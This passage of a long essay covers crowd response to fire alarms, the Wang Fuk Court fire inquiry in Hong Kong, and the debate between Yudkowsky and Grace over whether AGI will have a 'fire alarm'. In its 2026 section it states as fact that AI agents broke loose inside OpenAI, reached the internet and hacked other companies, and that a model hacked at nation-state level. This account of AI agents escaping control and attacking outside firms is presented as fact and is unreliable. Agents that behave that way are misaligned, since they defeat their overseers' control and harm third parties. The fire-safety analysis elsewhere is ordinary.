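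Prosecutors have so far looked mainly at the people responsible for the building and its safety. The 15th person they charged was a former municipal councillor, according to Swissinfo's *Prosecutors charge 15th person in fatal Crans-Montana fire* (2026), though charges aren't findings of guilt. Blaming guests for using their phones, like blaming panic, can draw attention away from the state of the building.

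### What videos of real incidents show

The best evidence on filming in emergencies comes from van der Wal and colleagues' study of 126 clips, described in the first section. They took 54 clips from a database of crowd disasters and 72 from YouTube searches for phrases such as "fire evacuation" and "terror attack". They excluded drills and any clip that showed nobody evacuating or needing to. Two people separately coded a sample of the clips and agreed on 91% of the codes, then one of them coded the rest.

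In 44 clips (35%), most of the visible people delayed. The researchers could time the response in the 78 clips that showed the start of the incident, and in 32 of those (41%) most people took 30 seconds or more to start leaving.

At least one person was concentrating on filming in 56% of the clips. This is a share of clips, so it doesn't mean that over half the people were filming. The table shows how often the researchers saw delay and filming under different conditions.

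| Condition | Delay, with and without it | Filming, with and without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm sounding | 49% and 28% | 78% and 45% |
| Recorded message | 35% and 35% | 80% and 51% |
| Live announcement | 29% and 36% | 57% and 55% |
| Staff guiding people | 20% and 42% | 50% and 58% |
| Visible or otherwise obvious threat | 26% and 47% | 47% and 68% |

People filmed less when there was an obvious threat. That difference was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for alarms, messages and staff, but filming remained more common when an alarm was sounding. The researchers suggested that people may film when the cues are unclear, as when nobody explains an alarm. If so, filming is partly a sign that people don't yet believe they are in danger. People who filmed usually didn't seem to hinder others, and the researchers found no case of someone blocking an exit to film.

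These figures probably exaggerate how much people film in emergencies, because visitors, bystanders and evacuees took most of the clips. We also can't tell from them whether a person who filmed would otherwise have left. Still, they are little evidence that people commonly stand and film a danger they have recognised.

Staff guidance had the clearest association with delay. The odds of delay were about a third as high where staff were guiding people as elsewhere, after allowing for the other conditions (95% interval 0.12 to 0.90). That fits the Marks & Spencer drills, in which most customers waited for an employee to tell them to go. Some of the association may arise because staff can more easily direct people who are already moving.

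Van der Wal and colleagues also reanalysed Lovreglio and colleagues' database of drills and fires. On average, people took 0.7 minutes to respond to a recorded message, 1.7 minutes to respond to an alarm sound alone, and 28 minutes to respond when there was no alarm. These averages can't show how much time a message saves, because the buildings differed in many other ways and some very slow responses in a few real fires raised the last average.

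The researchers chose 30 seconds as their threshold for delay because it is close to the most common response time in many studies and usually quick enough for a safe evacuation. They attribute the 100 deaths at The Station to delayed responses, made worse by crowding at the main exit. NIST's timeline makes it hard to accept delay as the main explanation, because most of the crowd started to leave at about the 30-second threshold. By then, a third of the time they had to escape was already gone.

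## Wang Fuk Court in 2025: an alarm switched off and an alert not sent

At The Station, most of the crowd had started to leave before the alarm sounded, so they learned almost nothing new from it. The residents of Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Hong Kong's Tai Po district, needed an alarm much more. They were in separate flats, and many couldn't see out because renovation contractors had covered their windows. On 26 November 2025, a fire spread to seven of the estate's eight 31-storey blocks, and in most of those seven no alarm bell rang in time. The fire burned for about 43 hours, killed 168 people and left nearly 5,000 homeless.

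The government appointed an independent committee, led by a judge, David Lok, to investigate the fire. The committee heard 80 witnesses in 30 public sessions (Chen, 2026, *‘Litany of failures’ blamed as Hong Kong’s Tai Po fire inquiry concludes*) and released a report of more than 1,000 pages on 29 October 2026. It found that a cigarette was the likely cause and placed primary responsibility on the building contractor, Prestige Construction & Engineering, and the project consultant, Will Power Architects. It also held four government departments partly responsible (The Straits Times, 2026, *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire*).

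Many of the details below come from the 627-page closing submission that the committee's lead counsel, Victor Dawes, presented in July. It sets out counsel's reading of the evidence, not the committee's findings.

### One switch for the pumps and the bells

In July 2025 Prestige began repairing the rooftop tanks that supplied water for firefighting, which meant draining them and shutting down the hydrants and hose reels. Its fire-equipment contractor, China Status Development and Engineering, admitted that it sent nobody to oversee the shutdown. *香港宏福苑火灾627页报告*, by the Shanghai journalist 吴 (2026), gives a detailed account of the submission.

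An employee of the estate's management company did the job instead. He said he wasn't qualified to operate fire equipment, so he had asked a colleague whether he should help. He remembered her saying yes, but she denied it. He didn't know the pump room well, and he turned off a main switch that controlled the alarm bells as well as the pumps.

The alarm then stayed off for months. The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months* puts the outage at more than six months. That conflicts with the July start of the tank repairs, less than five months before the fire.

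Several people could have caught the mistake. China Status had to notify the Fire Services Department of long shutdowns, and it sent several notices. In October the company urged Prestige to hurry because it couldn't keep putting the department off. But TVB News' *3rd hearing* (2026) reports that government representatives told the inquiry the department had received no form saying the alarm was off. Both accounts could be true if the notices mentioned only the water supply.

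A different company did the annual fire inspection. Its head noticed a problem with the fire equipment in 2025 and raised it with the estate's managers, who told him China Status was handling it. He still thought something was wrong but felt he shouldn't tell another firm how to do its job.

A disabled alarm is easier to overlook than one that keeps going off for no reason. Residents complain about false alarms until somebody repairs the system, but a disabled alarm is silent, so people discover the problem only during a test or a fire.

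In February 2026, after the fire, the Hong Kong Fire Services Department (2026) issued template notices for buildings whose alarm isn't working, with instructions for residents to phone 999 and inform the management if there is a fire. The head of the department later promised to control shutdowns more tightly and require contractors to justify them (Chen and Wong, *Contractors must justify shutdowns under tighter scrutiny*).

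### What happened to earlier warnings

Residents had been warning about the renovation for more than a year. The management company first logged a complaint about workers smoking on the scaffolding in July 2024. For later complaints, staff noted only that they had told Prestige, or Prestige and the owners' corporation. Residents also complained about smoking to the Labour Department at least eight times, and each time the department found that it couldn't establish the allegation.

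Other residents worried about the foam boards over their windows, and one burned a board to demonstrate the danger. Prestige replied in September 2024 that a cigarette end wouldn't set the boards alight, though a sustained flame could. The next month it agreed to use a different board in later phases of the work. It bought some but kept using mostly the old kind.

In October 2024 Housing Bureau inspectors tested the scaffold netting by holding a flame to it for 15 seconds, and it kept burning for another 10 until someone put it out. Staff from Prestige and Will Power were there, and the video they shared afterwards left out the part where the netting burned. A year later Will Power learned that inspectors were coming the next day and told Prestige, which had 115 sheets of fire-retardant netting bought in time for the test.

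In apartment fires, residents often wait for a second cue before they believe an alarm. An official inspection should have been a reliable second cue at Wang Fuk Court, but the people being inspected could choose which netting the inspectors burned as a test.

*Tai Po blaze*, by Wong and Cheng, reports that the fire service made no fire risk assessment of the renovation. One of the service's assistant directors told the inquiry that nobody had clearly written down who should handle which complaints about fire hazards, according to RTHK's *FSD vows better handling of fire safety complaints* (2026). The committee found that such complaints "fell into a vacuum".

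### How residents found out

The fire began outside Wang Cheong House, at the foot of the scaffolding. The times below come from 吴's article, Apps's *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (2026), and The Young Reporter's *Too big and too difficult*.

| Time, p.m. | Event at Wang Cheong House |
| --- | --- |
| 2:33 | A camera in a bicycle shed records faint smoke |
| 2:42 | Burning debris falls, and a man asks who has been smoking and set things alight |
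| 2:46 | Cameras pick up cries for help |
| 2:50 | Someone phones the fire service, and the building's caretaker sees the fire |
| 2:53 | A second-floor resident finds haze in the corridor |
| 2:56 | The first fire commander arrives |
| 2:58 | The netting catches fire, flames reach the roof within a minute, and smoke fills the stairs |

Workers on the scaffolding saw the fire first. They seem to have argued for three or four minutes about who was to blame, and somebody else made the first emergency call. Counsel's submission suggests that firefighters might have contained the fire if a worker had called them sooner.

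Residents indoors had only weak clues. In RTHK's *Wang Fuk Court residents say no fire alarms sounded* (2026), a woman in Wang Cheong House says her television lost its signal moments before she smelled burning. Neither was a clear sign of fire, particularly during building work.

The caretaker tried to raise the alarm but couldn't open the plastic cover on an alarm point near the entrance. She went up to the third floor to try again and failed there too. She told her manager, then stayed by the entrance directing residents out until burning debris blocked it.

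An engineering supervisor from the management company also tried. He couldn't get into Wang Cheong House, so he went to another block, found that its alarm didn't work, and turned the main switch in the pump room back on. He then entered two more blocks and got the bell ringing in one of them. Police stopped him from entering another block.

Police later questioned 450 households and concluded that alarms had rung promptly in only two of the seven burning blocks. Counsel also referred to six blocks with silent alarms in their submission. The two counts would be consistent if the alarms were also silent in the eighth block, which didn't burn.

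It is much harder to say how long residents took to leave. The second-floor resident who noticed haze at 2:53 ran down the stairs through smoke at about 3:00. Seven minutes would be slow for an apartment drill with a working alarm, but she had no alarm to warn her that the haze meant fire. One survivor's timing can't represent a whole building, and those who waited longest may be among the dead.

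Some people learned of the fire early but could not get out. Workers inside Wang Cheong House heard colleagues shout "fire" and climbed the scaffolding to the roof. When they opened the door to the stairs, black smoke came out, and they stayed on the roof until the next day.

### Would a working alarm have saved lives?

A lawyer for a director of China Status argued that fire alarms would have made no difference. He told the inquiry that even with a prompt warning, residents of the first block would have had less than 10 minutes to escape. Lok called the argument "hardly acceptable" and asked whether the contractor was trying to evade responsibility (Wong, 2026, *Claim that fire alarms would not have saved lives in Tai Po*).

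The lawyer had a strong interest in that conclusion, but his estimate of the time is about right. If the caretaker had managed to sound the alarm at 2:50, residents would have had about 8 minutes before smoke filled the stairs. Whether that would have been enough depends on how quickly they set off and how far they had to walk.

A rough calculation can combine the two. It assumes that residents would have started to leave as people did in the drill at the seven-storey Canadian apartment building described earlier, where half had set off within 1 minute 52 seconds. It also assumes that they lived evenly spread over 31 floors, walked down 2.5 floors a minute, and could use the stairs only until 2:58. The table also shows the result if everyone took twice as long to start. Percentages are rounded to the nearest 5.

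| Alarm sounds | Delay before leaving | Out by 2:58 | On the stairs | Still at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:42 | As in the drill | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 2:42 | Twice as long | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 2:50 | As in the drill | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 2:50 | Twice as long | 30% | 50% | 20% |

An alarm at 2:50 would have got many people out of the lower floors, so the claim that it would have saved nobody is very hard to believe. But about half the residents would have been on the stairs when the smoke arrived. They might have been worse off there than at home, although the fire was coming into the flats through the windows.

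In this example, sounding the alarm earlier helps much more than responding to it faster. Halving everyone's delay gets another 10 to 15% of residents out, while sounding the alarm 8 minutes earlier gets out another 50 to 55%. But at 2:42 the only people known to have seen the fire were the workers on the scaffolding, so a working alarm system would have helped then only if one of them had gone to set it off.

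The calculation optimistically assumes that everyone tries to leave, nobody queues, and older residents walk as fast as everyone else.

The case for an alarm is far stronger in the other blocks. Investigators established that one of them, Wang Sun House, was on fire by 3:20 at the latest. A warning at 2:50 would have given its residents up to half an hour to leave before the building caught fire. In the same example, 99% of them would have set off within 13 minutes, and the walk from the top floor takes 12 minutes. Somebody would still have had to sound the alarm in a building that wasn't yet burning. The staff of the World Trade Center's south tower faced a very similar decision in 2001.

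How many of the 168 victims an alarm could have saved therefore depends heavily on where they died. According to 紫荆's *香港大火听证会结束，独立委员会揭露承建商、政府等多方失当* (2026), the fire severely damaged about 60% of the flats in each of three blocks, and far fewer in the other four. This damage is a poor guide to where people died, because smoke can kill people in a flat that hardly burns.

The final report also blames the disabled fire systems for letting the fire get out of control, according to the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條's *宏福苑報告｜一文睇清報告全內容* (2026). This harm was separate from the missing warning, since the hydrants and hose reels had no water supply with the pumps off.

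### What silence told residents

A fire bell helps even though people often wait when they hear one. A resident who hears it and hesitates has still learned that something may be wrong, and will take the next cue more seriously. At Wang Fuk Court the bell was switched off, so residents had only a smell of burning to judge by.

It may have been worse than that, because residents who thought the alarm worked could take its silence as a sign of safety. Suppose a resident smells burning and puts the chance of a fire in the building at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If they expect the alarm to be ringing by then in 90% of real fires, and never otherwise, its silence cuts their odds to a tenth, or 1 to 40, which is a chance of about 2%. A resident who knows the alarm is off has no reason to revise the 20%.

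The figures are invented, but people did expect the alarm to sound. In a passer-by's video of the flames, someone in the background asks in disbelief why it hasn't. The fire department's new notices should prevent this mistake if managers know the alarm is off and post them.

TVB News' *Fire alarm sounds during Tai Po public hearing* (2026) reports that a fire alarm sounded during the inquiry's hearing on 30 March 2026, a day when residents were giving evidence. People who hear an alarm can try to find out why it is ringing, even if they doubt it. In most of the burning blocks at Wang Fuk Court, no alarm bell rang in time to prompt residents to check.

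### The alert that officials didn't send

The Hong Kong government did not send an emergency alert to mobile phones during the fire, though it has been able to do so since 2020. These alerts come with a loud, high-pitched tone. The government last sent one in March 2022, when it turned a hospital over to Covid patients, according to TVB News' *Gov't cites 'district level' incidents after emergency alert system not activated* (2026).

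Officials gave different reasons at different times for not sending a phone alert. In February 2026 the commerce secretary, Algernon Yau, called the fire a district-level incident and said that emergency vehicles' sirens had alerted residents, according to RTHK's *Govt explains skipping of phone alert over Tai Po fire* (2026). People indoors can learn from a siren that there is an emergency nearby, but not which building is on fire or what to do.

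Derek Chan, the fire service's deputy director of operations, gave the inquiry a fuller explanation in April. He said that with the alarms off and the windows covered, there was no other way to alert people in their flats. That is hard to reconcile with Yau's account, and it makes the phone alert seem more necessary. But Chan decided against sending one because it would have taken an hour to go out, the public knew little about the system, and "we couldn't predict the responses of residents", according to RTHK's *'No Wang Fuk mobile alert sent over response fears'* (2026).

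The best argument for Chan's decision is that the stairs in Wang Cheong House were already full of smoke when he arrived shortly after 3 p.m. A message telling everyone to leave would have reached people there at about 4 p.m. and might have sent them into the stairwell. That was a reasonable fear, since an instruction to evacuate had led many residents into smoke in the 1997 Ottawa fire. Chan's officers were instead phoning residents individually, according to HKFP's *‘Disaster’ alarm and emergency alert not activated for Tai Po fire*, so they could ask whether there was smoke outside the door before giving advice.

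Dawes pointed out that five of the seven blocks caught fire relatively late, so there might have been time to evacuate them (Wong and Ma, *Hong Kong fire services declined Tai Po alert over confusion fears*). Chan's worry about smoky stairs didn't apply to residents whose stairs were still clear, and individually phoning people who have called for help misses those who don't yet know they need to call. *Tai Po fire inquiry exposes gaps in HK's emergency call handling* (Lu, 2026) reports that the police and fire service also had no clear written arrangement for coordinating emergency calls.

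A better message could have served both groups by telling people in the burning blocks to wait behind closed doors unless fire or smoke reached them, and telling everyone in the other blocks to leave at once. That resembles the directive messages that worked in the Newcastle experiments. In fairness to Chan, a fire that jumps between buildings can make such a message wrong within minutes, and waiting behind closed doors was no longer safe for everyone in the first block.

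The fear of confusion is a weaker argument. China Daily (2026) describes it as a fear of a "panicked response", but research on real evacuations gives little reason to expect one. Residents' responses were also unpredictable without a message, since some would smell smoke and go into the corridor while others would stay in a block that was about to catch fire.

The hour needed to prepare an alert made it nearly useless for the first block, but it was also a reason to start immediately. By 6:22 p.m. the fire was still spreading and calls for help were rising, and Chan raised the fire to the second-highest alarm level. If officials had begun preparing a message at 3 p.m., they could have decided at 4 p.m. whether it would still help anyone, assuming the system allowed them to cancel it. By not starting, they gave up that choice when they knew least about how the fire would spread.

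Chan was deciding under great pressure, and Lok said that officers at the fire had faced "difficult decisions". According to another China Daily (2026) report, commanders at the scene didn't know which of the estate's safety systems were off, and firefighters told the inquiry that they had no official guidelines for evacuating a building whose alarm has failed.

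## The argument that AI has no fire alarm, tested against the evidence

Residents of Wang Fuk Court who believed their fire alarm worked could have taken its silence as a sign of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people make a similar mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He thinks they wrongly assume that something will alert everyone when AGI is close.

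### Yudkowsky's argument

His 2017 essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When they tested eight groups of three genuine participants, somebody reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If people had behaved as they did alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

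Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, sees that they look calm too, and stays put.

Yudkowsky then argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is. He can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. Yet he thinks people have no trouble walking out when an alarm rings. If so, doubt about the fire can't be what holds them back when they see smoke, because they should doubt an alarm even more. He concludes that an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

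Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. Even the leaders of a field can fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Impressive results are also ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than many had thought.

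Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts had much basis. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. He also cited a survey in which researchers expected that in 44 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but that all occupations would be automatable only in 121 years. A commenter on his essay pointed out that people asked about occupations had first given dates for several individual jobs, which may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. If so, the forecasts still depended heavily on how the question was asked.

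Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to put off work on AI safety until AGI is clearly near, because people who wait will start too late or never. He asks readers to imagine that everyone agreed AGI had an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then act without hesitation, he argues, uncertainty about the date isn't what is stopping them now.

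Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose cases in which the experts were wrong. He accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the technology was fifty years away. The examples show that such statements are poor evidence of when a technology will arrive, but they don't show that AGI is close.

His reasoning about smoke has a different weakness, since it assumes people respond readily to alarms. One early reader of the essay said they normally ignored alarms and hesitated even more at an alarm than at smoke. If that is common, people who hesitate at smoke may simply doubt there is a fire.

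### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, argues that it is common. She agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and takes no position on whether AGI will have an alarm. She disagrees with him about whether alarms work as he describes and whether people need one before they act.

She describes two filmed demonstrations. One repeated the smoke experiment with a smoke alarm also ringing. A person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed. One of them said she had been looking for "some sort of reaction from someone else". Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told Grace that the experiment was genuine but that his team never wrote it up. In the other film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and many grew more nervous. They left quickly once a person in a vest told them to go.

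Each film is weak evidence on its own, because it has no published results and an editor chose what to show. Actors who ignore an alarm also give a real participant some reason to think it is harmless. Grace also cites tweets from people ignoring alarms, though a commenter noted that some of those alarms may have been dormitory drills. She mentions the Woolworths fire too, but there is little evidence that diners' reluctance to leave explains the deaths. The experiment at Monument station in Newcastle supports her much better. It used ordinary passengers and no actors, and the crowd in the concourse stood through eight minutes of ringing.

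Grace proposes instead that people act more slowly on a risk when others are watching, but still act. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried with each exchange. This closely resembles what disaster researchers call milling. She expects people to respond to AI similarly, through "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", with a few people willing to risk embarrassment by speaking up early. She admits this may be too slow.

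### How an alarm might get people out

Grace lists several ways an alarm might work, but she didn't test them against evacuation research. The comparisons below are inferences from studies designed to answer other questions. They provide stronger evidence against an explanation than for it.

Yudkowsky's own explanation is that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, and Grace asks what exactly people would commonly know. They can't know that there is a fire, since most alarms are false. They might know only that the alarm is ringing, or that it is time to leave. The ringing wasn't enough in Newcastle, where everyone in the concourse could hear the bell and see that others heard it too. Telling people to leave wasn't always enough either, since the bare message to evacuate failed to move people at the foot of the escalator. Residents in the apartment drills also delayed behind closed doors,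 where nobody could see them look foolish. Cinema audiences, who sat in full view of one another and left almost together, fit Yudkowsky's explanation better, though they also had little reason to stay.

Grace adds that an alarm people sometimes ignore can't easily create common knowledge. If each of 20 people has a 90% chance of treating the alarm as a reason to leave, the chance that all 20 do is 12%, so nobody can count on everyone agreeing. But most people probably don't need everyone to agree, and may leave once they see two or three others reach for their coats.

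An alarm could also give a worried person impersonal evidence to point to. Grace thinks her housemates would find her reasonable if she checked the house because an alarm was ringing, but might find her foolish if she checked because she smelled smoke. She suspects this explains more of an alarm's effect than common knowledge does. Such evidence might have helped the woman whose husband held her back from investigating smoke while they watched a film, but it didn't help the woman in the bar drill, who could point to a siren and an open door and still sat down again when her companion shook his head.

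People may also leave for reasons unrelated to fear. Grace's examples are a frail mother who insists on going outside, and free beer in the car park. Evacuation studies offer more examples of motives to stay than to leave, such as the customers waiting at Marks & Spencer tills and the wages that World Trade Center employers docked in the 1970s. But the studies do suggest that making it easier to leave helps, as when Russian kindergarten staff wrapped children in blankets instead of dressing them.

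The evidence that authority gets people to evacuate is much stronger. Grace noticed that she had mostly seen people obey alarms in schools and dormitories, where someone would be angry if they didn't. Staff got most Marks & Spencer customers moving, and people in van der Wal and colleagues' videos delayed less often where staff guided them. But people also follow instructions to stay, which kept office workers at their desks in the 2008 fire and residents in their flats at Grenfell Tower.

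It is harder to test whether people follow a norm of leaving when an alarm sounds. Students in two American residences left fairly promptly at the three-pulse signal, though few people can identify it. Habit or a norm could explain that, but so could fear of the university authorities. Grace herself doubts that prior commitment, or deciding beforehand to leave if the alarm rings, matters much in fires. Drills are the closest thing to such a commitment, and the Malaysian hotel study gives only weak evidence that they help.

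The evidence gives less support to the idea that alarms work by being painful to hear. Grace remembers an alarm in an Oxford dormitory that was so unpleasant that people went outside to escape it. But one resident in the nursing home fire closed the door to deaden the sound, and a bell that rang for eight minutes didn't drive anyone out of the concourse in Newcastle.

Grace's best guess is that alarms mostly alert people who don't know about the fire. This fits the evidence from home smoke alarms and from The Station nightclub, where the crowd had already seen the flames.

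The evidence is therefore strongest for authority and for alerting people who are unaware of the danger. Information may be enough for people who have never heard of a danger, but those who know about it and are waiting to see what others do may need an instruction.

### Is embarrassment really the obstacle?

Both writers start from the idea that people hide their fear, but Grace ends up doubting it. Participants in the original experiment who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They described it as steam, vapour from the air conditioning or artificial smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They may have been covering up their embarrassment, but people in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Half of the people who were alone noticed it within five seconds, while the median time for the first person in a group was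 20 seconds.

Another of Latané and Darley's experiments is harder to explain by embarrassment. Participants heard someone having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they thought other people could hear it too, even though those people couldn't see how the participants reacted.

Grace also noticed that she would hesitate to do many things in front of others even when fear wasn't involved, such as wearing a cape in public or leaving a room because banknotes were falling past the window. She suggests that a person who walks out is implicitly asking the others to follow, and risks a snub if they don't. This could be tested by having people say "I'm just an unusually cautious person" as they leave, which admits fear but doesn't ask anyone to come. Saying this should make leaving harder if people mainly dislike looking afraid, and easier if they mainly dislike seeming to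 take charge.

She also asks whether the group is wrong. Three people who each think the smoke is probably harmless have more evidence between them than one person does, but only if each judged the smoke separately instead of copying the others.

### Can people act together without an alarm?

A commenter on Grace's essay accepted that most risks have no natural alarm but thought this was bad news. The commenter saw very little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster unless something creates common knowledge, and cited Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl accidents, and global warming as failures.

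Grace's essay gives some counterexamples. A few scientists raised concerns about recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The worry spread despite opposition and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. Grace says she checked the ozone case only quickly.

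Both lists are hand-picked, so neither shows how often people act in time. Global warming also fits the commenter's argument poorly. Most governments have publicly recognised the danger for decades and know that the others have too, yet the warming continues, which suggests that common knowledge of a danger isn't enough to stop it.

A simple model with invented figures shows what this disagreement depends on. Two rooms each hold ten people, and each person leaves once a certain number of others have left.

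| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of others who must leave first | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 |
| Leave if nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| Leave if one of the most willing goes without waiting | 10 | 1 |
| Leave if an alarm lowers everyone's number by two | 10 | 10 |

One brave person is enough to get everyone out of room A, as Grace hopes, but in room B that person leaves alone, and the others move only if something affects all of them. Even there, the alarm can work without creating common knowledge. If it makes each person a little more willing to go, some will leave and the rest will follow when they see them. The Marks & Spencer stores resembled room A, because a few staff who responded quickly got everyone else moving. Nobody has measured whether the people who make decisions about AI are more like those in room A or room B.

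Yudkowsky anticipates part of Grace's case with what he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a system that fails badly at an obvious problem won't suddenly behave competently after the next prod. The Newcastle experiment is evidence against applying this to crowds, because similar crowds in the same station moved quickly when given a better message.

Organisations look more like his description. At Wang Fuk Court, more than a year of complaints from residents changed very little.

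### What has happened since 2017

AI has since passed several of the milestones once proposed as alarms. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, and notes that none of them led to wide agreement that AGI was imminent. That is what Yudkowsky predicted. The explainer adds that some people thought the release of ChatGPT had some features of an alarm, because it made the public much more aware of what AI could do. In an online discussion the following year, one commenter concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong, since AI risk had become a mainstream topic. The discussion also included the suggestion that concern might fade within a year or so, and that people might later dismiss the danger as a stale problem from 2023.

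The events of 2026 were more alarming. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list some of them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. In March the AI company Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI. They soon reached the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was worse than OpenAI had first implied.

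If any of these events was an AI alarm, it didn't reach everyone. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes making the audience laugh at a book talk by asking why activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other.

Wennerberg thinks the people giving the warnings are partly to blame. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, in a tone that Wennerberg compares to sharing a fun fact. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, but added many dry qualifications. Walter Bailey was similarly calm when he announced the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, and he spoke from a stage where the audience expected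 jokes. A blogger's impressions and the laughter of one audience can't show that tone is the main reason people don't act on warnings about AI, and plenty of people have heard the arguments and disagree with them.

Insiders have changed their minds more gradually. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that over the previous few months he had become convinced that companies must improve AI more slowly. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay. This is closer to Grace's account of accumulating evidence than to a sudden alarm.

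The social barrier that Yudkowsky described has clearly weakened among AI researchers. He expected them to feel comfortable saying that AGI might be ten years away only once the signs were blatant, shortly before it arrived. Researchers now openly give much shorter estimates and say how likely they think human extinction is. Either the barrier fell earlier than he expected, as Grace's account would suggest, or AGI is very close. In both cases, fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation for why people who already say such things in public haven't agreed on what to do.

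### Does it matter if people ignore alarms?

Evidence that people ignore fire alarms undermines Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work. It may still strengthen his advice not to wait for one. Waiting succeeds only if three things happen:

chance that waiting works = chance of a clear signal × chance that people act on it × chance that enough time remains

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If all three were 50%, waiting would work one time in eight. Yudkowsky puts the chance of a clear signal close to zero, so for him the others hardly matter. But someone who thinks a clear signal is quite likely could still agree with his advice, because people might argue about what the signal meant, as they do with a bell, or act on it quickly and still be too late, like many people at The Station.

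Passengers who heard a directive message left promptly, and so did cinema audiences. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that people would ignore any signal about AI. How likely people are to act depends on what they are told and who tells them.

People can also act without an alarm, as most survivors from both towers of the World Trade Center did in 2001. But a violent jolt or a burning tower next door is much less ambiguous than most evidence about AI.

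Grace also argues, against Yudkowsky, that the lack of an alarm isn't itself a reason to act. In her example, people who suspected that the world was round shouldn't have become convinced of it merely because no decisive proof was coming. The case for acting has to rest on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and the downsides of acting early.

A resident who hears a fire bell can sensibly wait for a second cue if it is likely to come while the stairs are still clear. Yudkowsky's most important claim is that the equivalent cue for AI probably won't come in time, and fire research can't show whether he is right.

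### Where the comparison breaks down

People usually have an agreed plan for a fire alarm, whether to leave the building or to stay in their flats, but nobody has agreed on what they should do if an AI alarm rings. In April 2022 a post titled *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to declare that AGI could be near. The author soon retracted it as "rash and ill-conceived", and admitted that it had no clearly defined goals. That would be a serious flaw in any warning, similar to the flaw in the bare order to evacuate at Monument, which worked only where people could see which way to go.

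People also know what fire is. They have burned themselves, seen buildings on fire in the news and practised leaving school in a line. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to alarms at all because of this training, not because of common knowledge, and that they might need training for AI more than a clearer signal. Another commenter, replying to Grace, thought that an AI alarm would bring back no memories, because nobody has lived through anything like it.

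Fire alarms also have a track record, so a building manager can count how many were false and estimate the chance that the next one is real. Nobody can do this for warnings about AGI, because AGI will arrive for the first time only once. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Go, arguing that someone who had watched a thousand Earths might know whether a computer champion reliably appears ten years before AGI, but we have only one Earth to observe.

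Someone is usually responsible for sounding a fire alarm, though they sometimes fail to. The people best placed to notice danger from AI often work for the companies that would lose most by announcing it. The managers who checked and rechecked before evacuating an airport had a milder version of the same conflict of interest.

The most important difference may be that a person can escape a fire alone, whereas a company that stops developing AI is still exposed to what its rivals build. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

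Suppose the chance would rise to 90% if every company slowed down together, and stay at 80% if this one carried on regardless. If *q* is the chance that the others will slow down when it does, slowing down is better when:

90*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80, or *q* > ⅔

The 90% figure is invented, and a company has an interest in believing that the world is safer with it in the lead. But the example shows why common knowledge could matter more for AI than it does for fires. Each company needs to believe that the others will slow down, and the others need to believe the same about it. Yudkowsky's explanation of alarms fits this problem rather well, though it fits evacuations poorly because people mostly don't need their neighbours' agreement to leave. An alarm that convinced every company of the danger would not be enough unless it also gave them reason to trust each other.

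### Alarms are built

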